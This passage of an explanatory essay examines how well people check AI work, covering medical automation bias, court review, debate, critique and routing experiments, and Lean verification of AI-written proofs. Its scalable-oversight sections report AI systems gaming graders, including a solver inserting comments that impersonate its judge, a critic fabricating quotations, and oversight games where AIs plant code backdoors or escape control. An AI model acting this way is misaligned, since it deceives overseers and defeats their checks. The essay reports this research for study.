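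The AI's second opinion was also not fully independent of the doctor's. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. Everett and colleagues found that the doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI despite instructions to disregard it. A hospital that wants two separate opinions therefore has to keep the doctor's view from the AI until the AI has given its own.

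A doctor who matches a good AI might simply be copying it, and we can test this by seeing how the doctor does when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

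Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3. The flawed advice had planted errors in only three of the six cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 23 points. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, since the physicians were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In ordinary work, users would probably stop trusting an AI that was wrong half the time.

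Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

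People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. According to the review, explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. This is compatible with the gains from explanations in the 2026 meta-analysis. If explanations make people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, average results improve whenever the AI is right more often than the people are.

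The radiologists reading knee scans rejected too much of the AI's good advice, while those reading mammograms accepted too much of its bad advice. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would help the first group but hurt the second. Both groups lacked a way to tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, four writers argued in the medical journal JAMA that human correction may soon make care worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, limit the claim to cognitive work such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

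1. AI already equals or beats doctors at several of these tasks, and the gap will probably widen.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. So a doctor who stays in the loop to correct the AI's errors will probably make its results worse.

Much of the evidence supports only the claim that AI performs better than people, not that a human check improves its results. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a comparison on complex real cases in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first 60 percent of the time, against 15.9 percent for 20 internists on a subset of the cases. The comparison does not show what the internists would have done if they had seen o3's answers.

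The second step rests on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI didn't outperform the AI alone. Both report averages across the ways people have worked with AI so far, so they don't show that every arrangement must fail. In Everett and colleagues' study, the doctors scored about as well as the AI.

Emanuel explained the third step in an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), arguing that if AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The inequality above supports this unless doctors almost never override a right answer. They might achieve that by overriding the AI less as it improves, or by ordering another test when they disagree with it instead of substituting their own diagnosis. The argument is strongest when doctors make the final decision,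 have no information that the AI lacks, and keep overriding it at the same rate as it improves.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because this is care for people, and that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. That argument and doctors' legal responsibility may be good reasons to keep them, but neither shows that their corrections make diagnoses more accurate.

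The most relevant objection is that the studies measured the wrong thing. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that they weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that better scores on the steps of care may not make patients healthier, but it tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show that doctors improve on AI.

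The JAMA paper concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and says that unsettled rules on liability and payment are holding up trials in real clinics. Two of its authors also have a financial stake, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The paper's forecast that AI will be ready to work alone in some medical tasks by 2030 deserves more skepticism than the published experiments it cites.

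### Where people still add something

Courts offer a more encouraging case. When a person sued by a creditor never responds, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff have to find any defects themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments granted by a Los Angeles court in debt cases. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the creditor should have received less. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

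The researchers built an assistant that searches the filings, recommends whether each requirement is met, and cites the passages supporting its answer. They tested it with 66 law students, who produced 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it. On the average requirement, students were right about 94 percent of the time with the assistant and 88 percent without it. They also took 26 percent less time with it.

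The assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time. The students who used it scored higher than it did on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points each. Worledge and colleagues don't find this lead statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that AI improves people's work than that people improve on the work of a better AI. Still, the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and worked faster than students without it.

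The division of work probably helped, because the assistant did the searching and the students only had to decide whether the cited passage was enough. Checking a cited payment date takes seconds, while finding it in 55 pages takes a long time. The web agents' users, by contrast, often had to redo the task to check it. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about teams that divide a task also supports this explanation.

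The other favourable cases have different advantages. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history gave people information that the AI lacked. In the endoscopy study of colorectal lesions, the doctors were already more accurate than the AI, and most of their overrides were right. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide cases between the AI and radiologists according to the AI's prediction depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy. In each case, something other than the person's general skill shows where to trust the person over the AI: extra information, a part of the task the person can check separately, or a confidence score that sends the right cases to people.

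A less accurate person who rereads the same material has none of these advantages. Most paid checking of AI work may well be of this kind, particularly if the checker sees only the finished answer.

### What these experiments can miss

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the court study, students with the assistant were 91 percent accurate at checking whether the creditor had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, against 90 percent for students without it. But they caught 17 of the 18 real defects, while the others caught 11. They also raised slightly more false alarms, which cancelled most of the gain in accuracy. For the debtor, a missed defect is much worse than a false alarm, because it can mean paying too much, while a false alarm only sends the file back for another look.

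Rare defects hardly affect average accuracy. Only six of the 204 reviews involved a gap in the record of who owned the debt, and both groups caught half of those gaps. Two other requirements had no defects, so accuracy of 98 or 99 percent on those means only that students seldom raised false alarms.

The medical trials have the same difficulty with dangerous mistakes. Everett and colleagues graded 30 answers from the AI alone, on six cases. Even if none of the 30 had contained a dangerous mistake, the true rate could have been almost 10 percent. Written cases also leave out part of the work, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to include. According to the JAMA paper, doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features.

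A scoring rule can also count a correct judgment as a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues scored diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. A participant who noticed something the panel missed would have lost points.

A human check could therefore lower average accuracy and still be worth having. Suppose a reviewer adds two ordinary mistakes per 100 cases but prevents one disaster per 10,000. The reviewer does more good than harm if a disaster is more than 200 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. A trial with 250 cases would probably detect some ordinary mistakes but would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of including a prevented disaster. None of these experiments was large enough to show whether people prevent such disasters. The difficulty baggage screeners have with rare threats is a reason to doubt that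 they do.

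## Can AI help people check work they could not judge alone?

A person who only rereads a stronger AI's work rarely improves it. Researchers working on scalable oversight study how AI can help people supervise work they could not judge alone. Much of this research aims to improve the feedback used to train AI, but the same methods could help someone decide whether to accept finished work.

### Four methods on one question

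In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differ in only one word. Sentence A uses *klaku*, which means to weep, and sentence B uses *krixa*, which means to cry out. An AI that picked B would be wrong, but hardly anyone would know these meanings.

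In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the checker can question it. The AI might explain that *krixa* means "cry", which is true in one sense. The checker can ask whether that means weeping or shouting, but has to rely on the same AI for the reply.

In critique, a second AI looks for flaws in the answer. It might object that *krixa* means shouting. The checker can then look up two words in a dictionary, which is much easier than learning Lojban.

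In debate, one AI defends A, another defends B, and the checker picks the winner, usually after several rounds. The defender of B might say that mourners wail at funerals, and the defender of A might answer that the English sentence mentions no noise. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute when both sides are equally capable.

Routing by confidence sends people only the questions that the AI answers with low confidence. For example, the AI might answer the same question 50 times. If 48 of its answers match, the system accepts that answer, and if only 29 match, it sends the question to a person. This helps only if the AI is right more often when its answers agree.

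### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. The task used 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

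The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Individual online workers without AI help were right 75.1 percent of the time. Sentences had five or six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues then replaced the AI's verdict with the workers' majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

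The first row of the table follows from the published averages.

| Sentences | AI | Workers, majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 on which the AI was confident | 92% | 82% |
| 280 on which the AI was uncertain | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The sentences the AI was uncertain about were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell by 11 points while the AI's fell by 32. People and the AI therefore struggled with partly different sentences, and the AI's confidence showed which ones were hard for it. Without routing, the workers' verdicts would have made the results worse.

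### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested which kind of AI help works best on the uncertain sentences. They divided workers into ten groups, one without help and nine that each saw different parts of the AI's output. Only the group that saw search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did clearly better than the group without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these workers were right 79 percent of the time, versus 71 percent for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64 percent of the time, versus 61.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

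Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86 percent of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, so automation bias cancelled the gain. Another group saw a single-round debate, made up of two complete AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped nor misled them, possibly because it was so long that they ignored it.

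In a follow-up experiment with more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of workers who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 percent of the uncertain sentences. That brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. About 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong. About 125 of those were on sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident, so better help for the workers can't correct them.

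Practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, workers without help were individually right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 75.1, and routing sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent. The evidence no longer made a significant difference in that round, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made workers less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so routing may improve accuracy less on new ones.

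### Letting two AIs argue

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research.

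Participants chose which of two statements they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, another group questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and that statement was false half the time. The sample sizes below are calculated from the published percentages.

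| Method | Right before | Right after | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 80 people |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 92 people |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 89 people |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 72 groups |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 72 groups |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is statistically significant, but guessing alone could have produced much of it. Carro and colleagues recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each technology, but the debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gained almost nine points on average. After the debate, 53 of the 92 participants were right, which is compatible with guessing. The difference in final accuracy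 between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

The voting results come from grouping answers that Carro and colleagues had already collected, so they aren't a separate test. They roughly match simple arithmetic. If three people judge independently and are each right 58 percent of the time, their majority is right about 62 percent of the time, for three times the work. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after.

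AI judges gained less from debate than people did, and some lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. But after the debate, the five commercial models were right 79 to 96 percent of the time, far more often than the people. This is probably because the models already knew many of the facts. So debate may have improved people's judgment here, but an AI judge would still have been the better choice.

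### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues tested people in a more realistic situation, where they know the AI's answer and that it is usually right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and could ask an OpenAI model about them. Their accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 percent, but the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

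The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading the AI's answer to each one and then doing about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by the AI. For the funeral sentence, the list began with the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*.

Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, those without it 74 percent, and the AI 75 percent. The freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question for answers no better than the AI's own. Both groups also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

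An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, these people were less accurate if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves results even if people cannot detect the model's errors, but it stops working once the model knows everything they know.

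These experiments used OpenAI models from 2023 and short questions with two possible answers. In the published version of the study, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

### What a critic has to add

Some of the most positive debate experiments gave the AI debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the gain therefore came from finding evidence, which is also what helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers.

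Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic helped the judge, mainly by reducing how often it accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

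The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two combinations where debate failed. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the work itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one. With a critic, it often just summarised the critic's claims. Five combinations are too few for a general rule, and the judges were all AIs, but a person who repeats a critic's objection without checking it would have the same problem.

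Where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A buyer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly and avoid paying for a judge. A human judge adds something only if the critic might be wrong or dishonest and the person can tell when it is.

Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) instead tested critiques of critiques, with 32 experienced data annotators. On 64 difficult school mathematics questions, the annotators were right 44 percent of the time on their own, and an AI model was right about 63 percent of the time. The annotators were right 70 percent of the time when they could read two of the model's answers and two of its critiques.

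The model itself was right 64 percent of the time with the same material. The annotators got four more questions right than it did, a difference that could be chance. A further layer of critiques lowered their accuracy to 66 percent. The annotators also saved little time, as judging the critiques took 21 minutes per question and answering unaided took 23.

### Training with a critic

When a model trains against a fixed AI judge, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the solver's reward, r. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as the critic. The critic's reward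 was 1 − r, so it gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Sustaining accuracy matters more than reaching a higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

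The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, but the solver still became more accurate than it did without a critic. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised accuracy but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

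Neither experiment used human judges, so it's unclear how well people would resist an AI trained to persuade them. If the method also works outside mathematics, developers could train models on tasks without known answers and need fewer human verdicts to keep the grader accurate.

### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in capability between the overseer and the AI grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to deceive the other or escape its control. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher in general capability.

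| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a planted flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. All the success rates decline further as the gap grows, and debate's levels off at about 50 percent.

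The estimates already assume that overseers use several stages when that helps narrow the gap in ability between overseer and model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. But every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time.

Better overseers can still help. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, greater capability helped attackers more than overseers, because more capable attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The games are simple, developers' models have improved a lot since then, and no people took part, so these figures don't predict how well human oversight would work.

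### Fewer checkers for each piece of work

Routing lets a few people improve a large amount of AI work. In the fact-checking study, people had to look at only 15 percent of the sentences. That is 85 percent less work than checking everything, so the number of sentences would have to grow almost sevenfold to keep the same number of checkers busy. But routing creates work for people compared with accepting all the AI's verdicts, because it finds the sentences that people judge better than the AI does.

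Checking the 280 uncertain sentences took roughly 120 hours, because workers with the evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour and each sentence got about six ratings. This produced about 67 more correct verdicts than the AI alone would have given, at just under two hours each. The checking is worth paying for if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than two hours of a rater's pay. Once the AI is as accurate as people even where it is uncertain, no sentence is worth paying people to check.

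Debate could reduce the work further. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises other researchers' theory, in which AIs do most of the work and a person judges only a few steps, which is enough to catch a wrong claim in a long computation. But the theory defines those human judgments as correct, and in the experiments above people often got even short questions wrong.

### Experts and long tasks

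None of these experiments tested experts using the methods on a long piece of real work. The fact-checkers were online workers judging single sentences, and the debate judges were laypeople reading a few hundred words. An expert reviewing a week of an AI's research might do better, because they could check objections that a layperson has to take on trust. They might also do worse, because an error could be in far more places.

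Many proposals split long tasks into small questions that a person can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some of these questions may remain hard. For example, experts might disagree about how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. The answers may also share a mistake. When four studies each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all four mislead is 0.01 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if any error would come from one assumption they all share. Splitting still helps if each small question is easier to judge than the whole task.

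Most experiments also record only whether the final verdict was right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the real flaw, and may then fail on the next one. Its collection of expert-checked solutions includes arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is wrong but an incorrect reason for it. Long solutions with the errors marked are scarce because producing them takes experts a lot of time.

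There is also little evidence from ordinary use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. The paper also reports no known research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

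Better tests will be hard to run. Researchers usually test a method for checking work by having non-experts use it on a task that experts can score, so the researchers know whether it led to the right verdict. That works only while some people can judge the work unaided. For work beyond the best experts, researchers would have to wait to find out whether the verdict was right, which can take years for a research result.

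## What is left for people when proofs are checked by computer?

Mathematics mostly avoids this wait, because a program can confirm a finished proof in hours or days. AI also produces mathematical results faster than people can read them, so we can see in mathematics what people do once machines can both write proofs and check them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and he posted it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, rather than as a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. Fukui's *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that nobody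 had yet written out the argument for human readers, and that Alpöge said he had not mastered the surrounding mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are both code. A small program, which Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call the kernel, checks the proof one inference at a time. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by a few fixed rules. If the steps lead to the stated theorem, the proof passes, whether or not anyone understands it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so even running them took little human labour.

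The computer checks a proof only against the statement as someone wrote it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would eventually discover this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, can still be proved, so a failed proof won't reveal the mistake.

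Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, separates five questions that journals ask a referee. Lean answers one of them completely.

| Question for the referee | Does a Lean check answer it? | How people answered it for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument free of gaps? | Yes | They ran the kernel and several independent checkers |
| Does it prove what it claims to? | Partly | They compared the theorem with a definition that experts had vetted earlier |
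| Is the result new and important? | No | The problem was already famous |
| Can others follow it and use it? | No | Work on this had only begun by late November |
| Who deserves the credit? | No | Unsettled; Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive choice |

Referees were already unreliable at judging whether long proofs were correct. A panel of referees spent years checking a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, and reported being only 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. A computer check confirmed the conjecture in 2014.

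### Checking what the theorem says

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who checked it before making it public. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem that was announced. They therefore compared OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

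The committee found two faults that a Lean check would not have revealed. The formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. OpenAI had also not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

The Riemann proof avoided the first problem because its statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mathlib's early version of the hypothesis included the point 1, where the zeta function, whose zeros the hypothesis concerns, has no value. Lean assigns every function some value everywhere, and if the value at 1 had been zero, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Mathematicians noticed this, proved that the value is about −0.98, and rewrote the statement to exclude the point. Fukui calls the people who wrote and checked the statement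 the effective referees of a proof that did not exist yet. Their work serves every later proof that uses the same definition, so it doesn't grow with the number of proofs.

Some statements are much longer. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding exactly what it proves means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The proof is good evidence that no definition makes the theorem false, but it wouldn't reveal a definition that made the theorem too easy to prove.

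Readers can also mistake what a Lean file covers. Some of OpenAI's Lean files leave out the main theorem of the paper they accompany. The file for a paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, proves only a corollary. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies a different mismatch in OpenAI's proof that a model of fluid flow can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so the computer check gives no assurance that the written proof is correct. The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's halting argument, this result is about arbitrary texts, whereas a reader who finds a particular passage ambiguous can ask its author to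 rewrite it.

### Working through finished proofs

People also verify and rework AI proofs that nobody has fully explained. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network without relying on random choices, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Another algorithms paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cited theirs that same month.

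The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one by reading less of its input. An AI system proved it in early November, and the proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have read and understood the proof. They no longer needed to read it to establish that the theorem was true, but reading it gave them an argument they could use and teach.

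In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes a similar case involving OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with other experts and GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in two whiteboard talks. Aaronson thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone does. But AI helped with the studying, so people don't do this job alone.

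After a computer has checked a proof, people may still have to decide what to do about the result. Lattice problems are the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic had published a machine-checked quantum attack on some of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards, that it will probably improve, and that organisations should continue moving to lattice-based encryption. A proof can establish how fast an attack runs, but advising a bank on whether to change its plans also requires forecasting later attacks and weighing the alternatives.

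### More papers than anyone can review

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. OpenAI says its models took three hours per result on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Leike estimates that reviewing a machine learning paper takes twelve hours. At that rate, one person would need almost 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to review all 722 manuscripts, and certifying a long proof by hand would take far longer than twelve hours.

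STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is also receiving many more submissions. The two previous conferences drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit no more than five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The video gives reviewers a quick way to judge whether the author knows what the paper contains, though it can't show that a theorem is true.

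The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in many fields post papers before publication, has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. After the limit took effect, they rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The limit can't reduce submissions from people who would have posted only one or two papers a month.

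### Sending the checking back to the author

Reviewers, like buyers of programs, can also refuse work that isn't in checkable form. Fukui submitted a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer said the proof was very unlikely to be correct and, rather than search for a mistake, advised Fukui to write it in Lean with the help of AI agents.

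While doing so, Fukui found the gap. The manuscript relied on certain polynomials not being perfect squares, but a polynomial that isn't a square can still take square values. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1 when t is 0. Lean accepted the rest of the argument only once Fukui had written the missing claim down as a separate assumption. Fukui, not Lean, then noticed that the sixty pages contained no proof of it. The reviewer's brief note spared the journal a lengthy search.

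A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian refused to read a 12-page counterexample in AI-written prose and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. If such verification becomes routine, reviewers will have fewer proofs to check for gaps and more formal statements to compare with the paper's claims.

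AI can also help check papers that nobody has formalised. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI on a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, in which one agent suggests possible errors and another tries to confirm them. The paper reports that OSVerify found substantial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

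A review that finds no errors is still weak evidence that a proof is correct. Liu, who works on such systems, describes a number theory paper that three leading models reviewed for 12 rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, running on an earlier OpenAI model, then found one. So in mathematics without Lean, neither people nor AI can give the assurance that Lean's kernel does, but AI reads faster than people and already finds errors they have missed.

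### What understanding is worth

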